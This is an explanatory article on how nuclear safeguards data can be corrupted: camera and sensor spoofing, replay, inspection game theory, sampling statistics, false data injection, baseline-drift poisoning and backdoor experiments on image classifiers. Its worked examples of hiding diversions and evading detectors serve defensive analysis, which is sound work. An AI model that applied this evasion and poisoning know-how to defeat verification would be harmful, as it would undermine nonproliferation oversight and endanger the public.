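# Data poisoning, tampering and falsified sensor data in nuclear nonproliferation verification

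## How nuclear verification gathers its data and where the data can be corrupted

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state with a safeguards agreement declares what material it holds and where. IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, camera and seal records, satellite images and published information. Much of this evidence comes from equipment left for months inside the inspected state's facilities. Someone who corrupts the evidence could lead inspectors to miss a diversion (the undeclared removal of nuclear material from peaceful use) or to suspect one that never happened. The older ways to do this are tampering with equipment and falsifying its readings. Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data an AI model learns from so that it later makes errors,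 has become another way as inspectorates use software to sort more of their data.

### What safeguards verify

The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are correct, meaning that the declared material is all there, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. A camera in a declared storage hall helps check correctness, but it cannot reveal a secret plant elsewhere. To check completeness, the agency relies far more on environmental samples, satellite images and open sources.

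By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's yearly report to its member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, which widens the agency's role and helps inspectors look for undeclared activities.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports figures for 2025 from a video shown at the symposium's opening. That year, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. By the IAEA's count, its field work in 2024 covered over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Since one reactor site may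 need several of the nearly 1,400 cameras, many of those places must have none.

The number of cameras has grown slowly. The IAEA's handbook of its methods, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), gives 1,133 for 2009. The yearly number of satellite images has grown faster. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, puts it at 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. The 2025 figure for images is about five times the 2017 figure.

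### How the data streams fit together

Verification starts with information from the state, which sends the IAEA accounts of its nuclear material, descriptions of its facilities and, under an additional protocol, wider declarations about its nuclear activities. By mid-2025, 127 states were using the agency's secure web portal for such submissions.

Inspectors test these accounts by nuclear material accountancy, which the handbook describes as the basic verification measure. They count fuel assemblies or containers to find out whether whole items are missing. The count doesn't change if someone removes only part of an item's contents, so inspectors also weigh items and measure their radiation, to an accuracy of a few per cent. Small removals over a long time could fall within that margin. To detect them, the IAEA takes samples for laboratory analysis, which typically has an error below 1%.

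Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure everything again at every visit, which would be slow and costly. Once inspectors have verified a container, they can seal it and record the room around it. An intact seal and an unbroken series of pictures then provide continuity of knowledge, a record showing that the verified material has not moved or changed since. The old measurement is now only as reliable as the seal and the camera, so an adversary who defeats both does not need to falsify the measurement.

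Some of this equipment works without an inspector present. Unattended monitoring combines cameras with radiation detectors and similar instruments (about 400, by the IAEA's count) and can follow operations that last for weeks, such as the refuelling of a reactor. Some of the data goes to the agency in real time, and the rest stays at the site until an inspector reviews it there. Remote transmission has become important where inspectors have trouble getting in. In Ukraine, the IAEA says unattended equipment and remote data collection have played a vital part in maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities that the war made hard to reach.

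The IAEA added environmental sampling in the mid-1990s, mainly to find undeclared nuclear work. Laboratories test the samples for minute traces of nuclear material. Handling such material tends to leave traces, so a negative result is also useful. The IAEA analyses samples at its own laboratories near Vienna and through a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in member states, so many people may handle a sample before the result is known.

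Analysts use satellite images to compare a site with its declared layout and with its own past. In the usual method, change detection, they compare two images from different dates and look for new buildings, excavation or altered activity. A vapour plume over a cooling tower can indicate that a plant is running. Open-source information includes scientific papers, trade records, news and social media. The IAEA may also receive information from other governments and outside organisations, and Parada and colleagues note that some of its investigations of undeclared activities began with such information. The agency assesses it before relying on it.

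Analysts combine all of this in an evaluation of the state as a whole, looking for inconsistencies between its declarations and the other data. This cross-checking is the system's main defence against false data, because anyone who falsifies the accounts must also make the seals, camera images, radiation readings and satellite images agree with them. But these sources are less independent than their number suggests, since the inspected state writes the declarations and also controls the rooms, the power supply and often the communication lines that the cameras and detectors depend on.

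### What AI does in the system

Most AI now used in safeguards sorts material for people to review. The clearest example is camera footage, which inspectors have traditionally gone through by hand, although nearly all of it shows nothing of interest. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The software uses a layered neural network, trained on examples, to pick out the objects that inspectors care about. Authorisation is the agency's approval for routine inspection use, so the Canadian facilities are a real but small deployment.

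Euratom, the European Union's safeguards inspectorate, has begun a broader rollout of a tool from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. In one example from the JRC's *The JRC explains* (2026), the tool reduced the number of events for focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. That reduction measures labour saved in ordinary operation, not how well the tool would withstand deliberate evasion. The IAEA plans to build the same training software into its own review platform.

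The agency uses automated processing to help transfer paper declarations into its databases, and machine learning to help collect and process open-source material. It has also introduced a chatbot, a large language model that runs offline on its own computers, mainly for administrative support. It is less clear how far the agency has taken automatic ranking of documents. In October 2024, Parada and colleagues wrote that the IAEA had prototyped relevance ranking. Three months later, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of an expert workshop, listed help with prioritising open-source information among the gains already made.

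Satellite image analysis is less advanced. Parada and colleagues include satellite imagery among the data that the IAEA examines with AI, but they also describe AI help with such images as achievable in the near term and point to a shortage of labelled examples. The January 2025 workshop was still proposing that the agency develop internal benchmarks for the task. The workshop also suggested exploring whether multimodal models, which handle images and text together, could detect unexpected movements in surveillance footage.

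The workshop summary rules out using AI to replace inspectors and analysts or to recommend safeguards conclusions. An adversary who deceives a model has therefore not yet produced a false conclusion, but has gained influence over which pictures and documents a person examines carefully. That influence is likely to grow. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, which lists what the agency wants and needs funds for, includes both AI analytics and wider use of remote monitoring.

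### One camera frame, from the scene to the analyst

The possible attacks are easiest to tell apart by following a single picture along its path. In this hypothetical example, a camera on the wall of a hall where spent reactor fuel is stored in casks records a frame at regular intervals.

*Staging* means arranging a real scene in front of a working camera so that it accurately records something misleading, such as a look-alike container in place of the real one or a diversion disguised as a routine transfer. Nothing inside the camera can prevent this, because the camera is working correctly. Inspectors need another kind of evidence, such as a radiation measurement that an empty container would fail.

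*Spoofing* is making a sensor or data stream report something false. Someone could spoof a camera by putting a false view in front of its lens. This differs from staging, in which the objects really are where the image shows them. A blocked lens or a failed lamp is less effective at deceiving the inspector, who will notice that the picture is dark but won't know what happened in the meantime.

Once the camera's sensor has turned light into numbers, cryptography can help protect the data. Data authentication proves that data came from a given device and has not changed since. It commonly relies on a digital signature, in which the camera uses a secret key to compute a code from the frame. Any later change to the frame makes the check of that code fail. This protection starts only when the camera signs the frame, so an intruder who could insert a picture between the sensor and the signing step,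 or steal the key, could produce a false frame with a valid signature. The current IAEA camera therefore encloses the sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys together in a tamper-indicating core, which shows when someone has interfered with it.

The frame may then sit in storage at the site. *Alteration*, which means changing genuine data after capture, is unlikely to work on signed pictures as long as the keys are safe. *Withholding* is cruder and harder to remedy. It covers every way of keeping data from the inspectorate, from deleting a file or cutting the power to refusing access. Inspectors can use frame numbers or dates to tell that pictures are missing, but not what they showed. Missing data can create the same uncertainty about a whole country. According to the IAEA (2026), the agency wrote to Iran in January 2026 about nuclear facilities affected by military attacks.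 It warned that without declarations, reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

A connected camera sends its frames to a regional office or to Vienna. The 2011 handbook states that safeguards data crosses unsecured transmission paths, both between the parts of a system and on the way to headquarters, and that the agency must therefore verify its authenticity. The typical danger is *replay*, a kind of spoofing in which someone presents genuine old data as current. For example, last month's frame of the quiet hall still carries a valid signature from the right camera when someone passes it off as today's. The handbook therefore treats time stamping as a separate data-security requirement alongside authentication.

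None of the attacks described so far depends on AI, but some surveillance frames are also used to train machine learning models. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the European tool. Because facilities differ so much, the system trains a dedicated model for each camera and each area of interest within its view. It takes a vision model that has already learned general features of images and adds a small classifier that sorts frames into two classes. Two techniques reduce the labelling work. In active learning, the software selects the examples whose labels would improve the model most, and a person labels them. Label propagation then applies those labels to similar frames.

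*Data poisoning* could enter such a process at several points, most obviously through the labels. Because propagation copies a label to other frames, a careless or malicious label could do more harm than it would in a set that people had labelled frame by frame, although this is inferred from the design and has not been measured. The general vision model is another point of entry, since whoever trained it chose data that the inspectorate may never have examined. The least obvious is the hall itself. The training frames show the inspected state's own facility, so the state can influence them without access to the inspectorate's computers. If an unusual but harmless crane movement happens repeatedly while inspectors are gathering examples, they will correctly label it harmless, and the model will learn to ignore it.

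A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted through data poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular marking on a container. The model performs well on frames without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary footage would not reveal the backdoor.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model produces the wrong output, without changing the model or its training. In the hall, this might be a change to an object's appearance that looks unimportant to a person but causes the classifier to misidentify the object. If the change is on the object itself, the camera will sign the resulting frame like any other, and the frame will pass authentication. Better cryptography can't stop staging, or poisoning and evasion through the scene, because they all happen before the camera signs the frame.

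An analyst reviews the data last. Before AI, the analyst's weakness was fatigue after hours of empty footage. A tool that narrows 700 events to 11 lets the analyst examine each of the 11 properly, but leaves little reason to return to the other 689. Making the model discard one event may therefore be enough to hide it, unless somebody also checks a random sample of the discarded events.

The same terms apply to the other data streams. An adversary can spoof a detector with a misleading radiation source, swap a sample between the site and the laboratory, fabricate a satellite image, or plant a document on the web. False declarations are the oldest of these attacks, and nuclear material accountancy exists to detect them.

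### Who would corrupt the data, and to what end

The host state is the inspected state, which together with the facility operator controls the site where the monitoring equipment stands. No other adversary has comparable advantages. Its staff lawfully enter the building every day, know where the cameras point, and have time between inspections to prepare and rehearse. Some states also help provide the equipment itself. In its 2025 report, the IAEA thanks national and regional authorities for supplying cameras and hardware for equipment they use jointly with the agency, and for helping to develop the software that reviews the data. Such sharing saves money and is part of normal cooperation, but a security analysis cannot assume that the host has access only to the outside of the equipment.

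The host state also has the most to lose if tampering is discovered, because it is the natural suspect. A broken seal on its territory counts against it even if inspectors never learn why the seal was broken. It would therefore prefer an attack that looks like an accident, but reliable equipment makes this harder. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, unattended monitors, electronic seals and related measuring systems, which by its definition means less than one failure per thousand uses. Several failures in one hall that all helped the state would therefore be conspicuous.

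An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access. One might be a facility employee who steals material for money and needs to hide the loss from the operator, the state and the IAEA. Others could work at an equipment manufacturer, a sample laboratory or the inspectorate itself, and may be able to reach signing keys, training labels or the model file without ever visiting the facility. Safeguards equipment built to resist the host state only partly protects against insiders, because they may be among the people authorized to open it.

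An outside hacker or a rival state usually lacks physical access but can still reach networks and data from public sources, including websites, social media and third-party satellite images. The open-source information used in safeguards is therefore a more natural target for such an adversary than a sealed camera.

These adversaries may want opposite results. Some may want to create false assurance, so that inspectors conclude nothing is wrong while material goes missing. Others may want to raise a false alarm, which casts suspicion on an innocent state or makes the monitoring look too unreliable to trust. Parada and colleagues make this distinction for satellite imagery, warning that states could use AI to forge images either to implicate others falsely or to conceal their own illicit activities.

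False assurance is harder to create than a false alarm. A state hiding a diversion must keep every data stream that might reveal it consistent with the false account for as long as the deception must last. One piece of contradictory evidence, such as a planted document or a forged image of a new building, can set off an inquiry, and a rival state has a legitimate channel for submitting it. The IAEA will examine the item and may well reject it, but the examination takes up analysts' time, and the accusation may already be public.

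A host state could also benefit from false alarms. If a detector in its facility repeatedly raises them, inspectors will come to regard the instrument as faulty, and the state can cite that history to explain away a real alarm.

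## What statistics and game theory say about falsified data

If an operator and an inspector weigh the same container on different scales, they will get slightly different results even when both are honest, so inspectors can't treat every discrepancy as a lie. A state can use this to hide false data by keeping each falsification about as small as an ordinary measurement error. Since the early 1960s, mathematicians have studied how much a state can hide in this way and how much measuring inspectors must do to find it.

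### Inspection as a game

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation report, Dresher (1962) addressed a problem that factory quality control does not have, which is that the inspected side may tamper with the items before inspectors draw their sample. Dresher treated this as a game between two players. The inspector lacks the resources to check everything, and the inspected party chooses whether and how to break the rules. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

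In the smallest version of Dresher's model, the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the state may cheat once. The state gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 if it complies. The inspector's payoffs are the reverse. The state can see whether the inspector came in the first period. If so, it can cheat safely in the second. If not, it does better to comply.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, solve a general form of this game. With Dresher's payoffs, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. The state then gains 1/3 on average, whether it cheats at once (2/3 − 1/3) or waits. If the state could not see the first visit, the inspector could choose the period by coin toss and hold the state's average gain to zero, so the state's whole advantage comes from knowing what the inspector has already done. Similarly,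 a host that falsifies data gains from learning which records inspectors have checked or which containers they will remeasure.

Inspectors want to deter cheating as well as detect it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reduces deterrence to one condition. Let d be what a state gains from an undetected violation, b what it loses if caught, and β the probability that inspectors miss the violation. The state does better to comply when β is below b/(b + d). If the gain is four times the loss, for example, the probability of detection must exceed 80%. In a conference presentation, Krieger and co-authors use the same idea to define safeguards as effective when compliance is the state's equilibrium strategy.

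False alarms harm both sides, so an inspector who is sure that the state complies would rather not verify, and a state that expects no verification would rather cheat. In Avenhaus's model, steady compliance is then no longer an equilibrium. The inspector can solve this by publicly committing to verify with a test strict enough that a state that believes the commitment gains nothing by cheating, and by accepting the false alarms that come with it. The inspector can announce how strict the test is and still keep secret which items it will cover.

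Arms control officials have complained that analysts always assume a state might cheat, even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus answers that analysts cannot show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Remeasuring a sample

Suppose a store has 200 containers, each recorded as holding 2 kg of plutonium, and the state has secretly removed 8 kg in all. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. To hide the loss, the state leaves its records unchanged. Every container that now holds less plutonium than recorded is a falsified item.

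*Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) distinguishes two ways to check such records. In attributes sampling, inspectors look for differences so obvious that any remeasurement reveals them, and false alarms do not occur. In variables sampling, inspectors have to allow for measurement error, which makes false alarms possible.

For attributes sampling, let N be the number of containers, r the number of falsified ones and n the number that inspectors pick at random and remeasure. The chance that they find at least one falsified container is

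1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only honest containers. If the state has taken 0.8 kg from each of 10 containers and inspectors remeasure 40 of the 200, the fraction is about 0.10 and the chance of detection is about 0.90.

The state would do better to empty four containers completely. It would still get its 8 kg, but inspectors making the same 40 remeasurements would find a falsified container only 59% of the time. They would have to remeasure 87 containers to get back to 90%. It would take less work to add a quick radiation check of many more containers and save the precise measurements for a smaller sample.

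*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) extends the formula to instruments that can miss a falsified item. If each falsified container had a 50% chance of passing its remeasurement, the chance of detection in the ten-container example would fall from 0.90 to about 0.66.

### Small falsifications in every record

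The state could instead take 40 g from every container. Every item in any sample would then be falsified, but by only 2%. Suppose the inspectors' instrument has a random error of 60 g (one standard deviation) per container, and they raise an alarm when a container measures more than 180 g (three standard deviations) below its record. If they remeasure 40 containers, the chance that at least one triggers the alarm is only about one in three.

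Adding up the differences works much better. The difference statistic is

D = (N/n) Σ (reported − remeasured)

where the sum runs over the remeasured containers and N/n scales it up to the whole store. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, whereas the missing 40 g always counts in the same direction. Let M be the total falsified amount and σ the standard deviation of D. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the state has spread the falsification evenly, D is centred on M instead of on zero. An alarm threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the chance of detection is

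Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. Detection therefore depends on the ratio M/σ. For M = 8 kg and σ = 2.4 kg, the ratio is 3.33 and the chance of detection is about 95%. The item-by-item test, which managed one in three, has almost the same false-alarm rate over 40 containers. If the state took only 4 kg, the chance of detecting it through D would drop to about 51%.

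The value of 2.4 kg fits this store. The random errors contribute 1.9 kg when scaled up from 40 containers to 200. An error that all the measurements share, such as a faulty calibration, contributes 1.5 kg if it is a little under 0.4% of the 400 kg in the store. The square root of the sum of the two squares is 2.4 kg. Burr and colleagues point out that more sampling reduces only the random part. In a store four times as large, the shared error alone would be 6 kg, and inspectors who remeasured every container would still have less than a 40% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

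*The effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the IAEA's sampling plans assumed only item-by-item tests. It examines whether inspectors could take smaller samples and keep the same chance of detection by adding the difference statistic, which is better at exposing small falsifications in many records.

A state that takes nuclear material can hide part of the loss in false records and leave the rest unexplained. The unexplained part appears in material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the opening inventory plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing inventory. A state that removes 8 kg could falsify its records by 4 kg and leave the other 4 kg in MUF, hoping that neither figure is large enough to cause an alarm. TECDOC-261, an IAEA technical document on inspection statistics, includes a test on MUF − D, which corrects the operator's balance by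 the differences (D) that inspectors find. With the signs set to match the balance, the two parts add up to 8 kg however the state divided them.

All of these tests need a value for σ, which inspectors estimate from earlier pairs of operator and inspector measurements. In one simulation by Burr and colleagues, a sample of 22 items out of 200 was enough for a 95% chance of detecting 8 kg. With only four earlier pairs, the estimate of this sample size was typically off by about 13 items, and with more pairs it was still off by six to eight.

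The simulation treated all past differences as honest errors. An operator could therefore make its declarations noisier than necessary for several years, which would inflate the estimate of σ and raise the alarm threshold. This tactic is inferred from the method rather than from a recorded case, and conspicuously poor measurements might themselves attract attention.

When inspectors use several tests, a state would look for the mix of amounts and containers that the tests are least likely to catch, so inspectors have to judge a plan by its worst case. A real plant has too many options to work through by hand. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) combined a game solver with a simulated centrifuge enrichment plant to find the best use of a limited inspection budget.

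Other researchers have trained software to act as both diverter and inspector. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards*, one program learned to choose the most threatening diversion of reactor fuel, and another learned to recognise diversions from simulated counts of antineutrinos, particles that escape from every running reactor. In a case study, the trained models were only partly robust and performed worse than statistical classifiers.

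### Falsified readings that agree with each other

Remeasurement requires an inspector at the site. Between visits, inspectors can check unattended instruments only against one another, for example by comparing what flows into a process with what flows out. Control centres for electric power grids run the same kind of check, and Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a general way around it. They describe the meter readings as

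z = Hx + e

where x lists the unknown quantities that describe the system, H is the matrix that converts them into the readings the meters should show, and e is the measurement error. The control centre calculates x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings. It then looks at the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. A large residual means that at least one meter is probably wrong.

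If an attacker adds a falsification a = Hc to the readings, for some vector c, the best estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, as *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) explains. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂, the same as before. The attacker has made up a different state of the system and given every meter the reading it would show in that state.

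In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually insert a chosen false value into one quantity by altering just 10 meters. They stress that an attacker must know the grid's layout, which changes often and is normally known only at the control centre, and must have access to the meters, many of which are guarded. These obstacles would do little to stop a host state, which already has both the knowledge and the access.

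Liu and colleagues worked with linear equations, which only approximate a real grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual checks can also fail in more accurate, nonlinear models when the false readings obey the physical relations between the meters.

An example with three meters shows how this would work in a nuclear plant. Meter 1 measures the material that enters a process, meter 2 the product and meter 3 the waste, so reading 1 should equal the sum of readings 2 and 3. In one batch, 10 kg enters, and 9 kg leaves as product and 1 kg as waste. The operator wants to hide 1 kg of the product. If it lowers only the product reading, to 8 kg, the balance has a gap of 1 kg. If it also lowers the input reading to 9 kg, the readings are 9, 8 and 1, and the balance closes. In the notation above, x is (product,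 waste), H has the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), c is (−1, 0), and a = Hc is (−1, −1, 0).

Authenticating one meter is not enough. If inspectors authenticate only meter 1, the operator can no longer alter its data unnoticed but can still report 8 kg of product and 2 kg of waste. If inspectors authenticate any two meters, the balance determines the third reading, and any false value for it leaves a gap. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* gives the general rule for power grids: protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A basic set is one from which the control centre could calculate all the unknown quantities. The plant in the example has two unknowns, so it needs two protected meters. An inspectorate can therefore leave some instruments unprotected and save the cost of the extra hardware that authentication requires.

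When measurements have errors, as real ones do, the operator can again hide some missing material. Suppose the error in an honest balance has a standard deviation of 0.1 kg and inspectors set the alarm at 0.3 kg. An operator who sees the two authenticated readings before writing the third could keep the gap at 0.2 kg in every batch. After 40 batches, 8 kg would be missing without an alarm. The sum of the gaps would reveal the loss, since independent honest errors would typically add up to only about 0.6 kg over 40 batches.

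But inspectors who wait for the sum learn of the loss late, and in safeguards the delay usually matters. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the IAEA's critical times, based on how long a state would need to turn material into weapon components, range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. Avenhaus and Zamir (1993), in *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, model repeated material balances as a game and begin with a version in which the time of detection does not matter.

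### A detector that keeps relearning what is normal

Adding up deviations over time works only if inspectors measure them from a fixed reference. Detectors age and plants change their routines, so a monitoring system may instead keep updating its baseline. An adversary can then corrupt the baseline with false readings alone, which is a simple form of data poisoning.

Suppose that a detector stores a baseline and, after every reading, moves it 2% of the way towards that reading. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ from the baseline, where σ is now the normal spread of single readings. An adversary who controls the readings holds each one 2.9σ above the current baseline. No alarm sounds, and each update raises the baseline by 0.02 × 2.9σ = 0.058σ. After about 172 updates, or about a week at one update an hour, the baseline has risen by 10σ. The detector now accepts as normal a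 reading 10σ above the original baseline, which is more than three times the original alarm limit.

The attack is faster if the detector also relearns σ with the same weight, because large deviations then widen the alarm limits, which allows even larger deviations. The adversary needs about 38 updates to move the baseline by 10 times the original σ.

Both figures apply to an adversary who can write the readings directly. Someone who moves a real radiation source closer to the detector cannot control the random scatter in the readings. If they kept the average reading 1σ above the baseline, they would need 500 updates to produce the same shift and would trigger about 11 alarms, compared with about one from an undisturbed detector.

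The most direct defence is to keep the original baseline and compare the current one with it. If inspectors set a limit of 3σ on the total shift, they would catch the 172-update attack after 52 updates. But ordinary ageing may eventually reach the same limit, and inspectors would then have to decide whether to accept a new reference. Accepting it would benefit a host that has been influencing the readings. Inspectors can make this decision more safely if they keep a radioactive source of known strength under their own control, because measuring it shows whether the detector itself has changed.

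Another defense is a cumulative sum test, which adds up deviations over time so that several small ones can trigger an alarm. A typical version subtracts an allowance of 0.5σ from each deviation, resets the running total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes 5σ. Readings held at 2.9σ add 2.4σ each time, so they trigger the alarm on the third reading even though the baseline is moving.

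The adversary could respond by staying only 0.5σ above the current baseline. Ignoring random scatter, the test's cumulative total would never grow, but the 10σ shift would now take 1,000 updates. If inspectors apply the same test to deviations from the original baseline, they catch even this slow drift by the 33rd reading. Cumulative tests and fixed references therefore work best together. Similarly, an inspectorate that retrains an image classifier on recent footage should also require each new version to pass a fixed set of old test images.

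### Where real sites depart from the models

The sampling formulas apply only when inspectors have a complete list of items, choose from it at random and can measure whatever they choose. Much nuclear material cannot be sampled this way. Richter notes in *Containment and Surveillance* that a large part of it is now inside shielded process pipes or thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for regular stocktaking. Where inspectors make only qualitative measurements or none, they cannot calculate a probability of detection. Richter also doubts whether this probability is still meaningful at large processing plants, since it falls as the amount of material grows. Both problems make seals and cameras more important, although there is no comparable formula for how likely these are to reveal a diversion.

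The host handles the items even when inspectors can access them. If it learns which containers inspectors have picked, it may have time to refill them with material from others. The 90% in the earlier example then no longer applies, even though the inspectors' records would look normal. To prevent this, inspectors need to draw the sample at the last moment, or seal or watch the whole store from the draw until the last measurement.

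The equations for linked sensors are a reliable check only if they include every route the material can take. A hidden pipe that bypasses all three meters would leave their balance intact, even if inspectors had authenticated every meter. Someone could also deceive the sensors themselves and keep the balance intact, and authentication would not prevent it. Inspectors therefore have to verify the plant's design as well as its data.

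The payoffs are also unknown. Avenhaus and Krieger call the state's gains and losses political parameters, and no inspector can measure how much a government wants a weapon or fears sanctions. The models are therefore more useful for comparing inspection plans than for predicting whether a particular state will cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger write that some inspection games give concrete advice, while others treat idealised problems for which they know of no real application. The best plan can also be impractical. If a model allows inspections at any moment, its best plan might send inspectors to a plant in the early hours of a Sunday, when nobody will let them in.

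The models also depend on a description of how unfalsified data behave. Engineers can write down H for a set of flow meters, and inspectors can estimate σ for a scale. A neural network that sorts camera frames has no such short description, so researchers must test how much false data it takes to make the network missort them.

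## Experiments that corrupt a model's training data

A model that sorts images learns from labelled examples. For each example, the training software compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to bring the two closer. The software doesn't check whether labels are true, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence what the model learns. Researchers have measured how many examples an attacker needs to control, mostly with public datasets and fairly small models.

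### How poisoning works

In *label flipping*, the simplest method, the attacker mislabels some pictures without altering them. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Flipped labels shift the boundary, so the classifier makes more mistakes on everything. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out that this requires controlling many examples and may arouse suspicion. An attacker who flips labels in only one class is harder to notice, because the model still works on the others.

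In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters the training images while their labels stay correct. One version exploits the features, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before classifying it. Suppose an attacker wants a model not to flag a particular frame that shows an open cask. They take pictures of an idle hall and change the pixels slightly until the features resemble those of the open cask. A person still sees an idle hall and labels it correctly, so the model learns to associate those features with an idle hall. Cinà and colleagues note that this fails if the owner also retrains the part of the network that computes the features, since the resemblance then disappears.

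A *backdoor* trains a model to give a particular answer when a trigger appears in its input. The best-known early example is BadNets, from 2017, in which a yellow sticker caused a traffic-sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attacker only had to add the sticker to some training images and relabel them, which required almost no knowledge of the network.

A toy model shows why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. The model decides whether a camera frame shows a cask being moved by calculating

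s = 4m − 2

where m is 1 if a cask is moving and 0 if not. It flags the frame when s is above zero. An attacker now adds 50 training frames in which a cask moves past a yellow marker, all with the label "nothing happening". No other training frame contains the marker, so the training software can fit these 50 without getting any others wrong. It adds a term for the marker:

s = 4m − 5t − 2

where t is 1 if the marker is in view. A moving cask without the marker still scores 2, and the model flags it. With the marker it scores −3, and the model ignores it.

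Suppose the inspectorate tests both versions on 1,000 ordinary frames. Since t is 0 in all of them, the two formulas always give the same answer. If poor lighting makes the clean model misjudge 20 frames, the poisoned model misjudges the same 20, and both are 98% accurate. But if the inspectorate tried 100 frames showing both a moving cask and the marker, the poisoned model would miss every one. Real networks have no separate term for a marker, but they usually have enough spare capacity to learn both the real task and the exception.

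### Backdoors in satellite-image classifiers

Of the models tested, land-use classifiers are the most similar to the software an analyst might use on satellite images. Brewer, Lin and Runfola published the first backdoor experiment on them in 2022. According to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, they used VGG-16, a standard network, and two sets of images, the UC Merced land-use collection and pictures of roads graded by quality. The trigger was a white square of 25 × 25 pixels in the corner, about 1% of a UC Merced image. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending heavily on which classes they targeted, so an attacker who could not test the finished model would not know whether the backdoor worked.

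In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) used a trigger much harder to see than a white square, which an analyst could easily spot. They blended a faint second picture into the coarse tones of each image and left the fine detail alone. They poisoned 30% of the training images and changed each poisoned image's label to the next class in the list. One test used 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes, with half the images used for training. ResNet-18, a common network, was 94.7% accurate after clean training. After poisoning, it was 91.7% accurate on clean images and 3.8% accurate on images with the trigger. The method also worked on models that label every pixel, and one poisoned model marked water as railway in pictures of Zurich.

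A person could easily spot the false labels, even though the trigger itself was nearly invisible. With 30% of labels false, someone who compared ten random training images with their labels would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The attack is therefore more dangerous to someone who downloads a large dataset and never checks it than to an inspectorate that labels its own data.

In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2024), Islam, Wu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, a contractor who trains the whole model and hands it over to a customer. They used 27,000 satellite images with 13 bands each, most of them outside visible light, and poisoned 10% of the training images in every class. In one variant they placed the trigger in only some of the bands. The customer rejects any model that performs badly on a private test set, but a backdoored model passes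 this test.

### Sound recordings and reactor data

Unattended safeguards sensors produce long records in which the important events are rare. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, studied a similarly imbalanced dataset of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars and trained a small neural network on the result. Averaged over three runs, the network misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without poisoning.

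Overall accuracy barely reflects the damage because trucks are so rare. If a class makes up a fraction β of the test examples, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most β, which is 2.7 percentage points for trucks. The same arithmetic applies to surveillance footage. In the earlier European example, the software picked out 11 of 700 events. If only those 11 mattered, a model that missed them all would still be right about 98.4% of the events. Inspectorates should therefore measure accuracy separately for each class, which would have exposed Dahme's attack at once.

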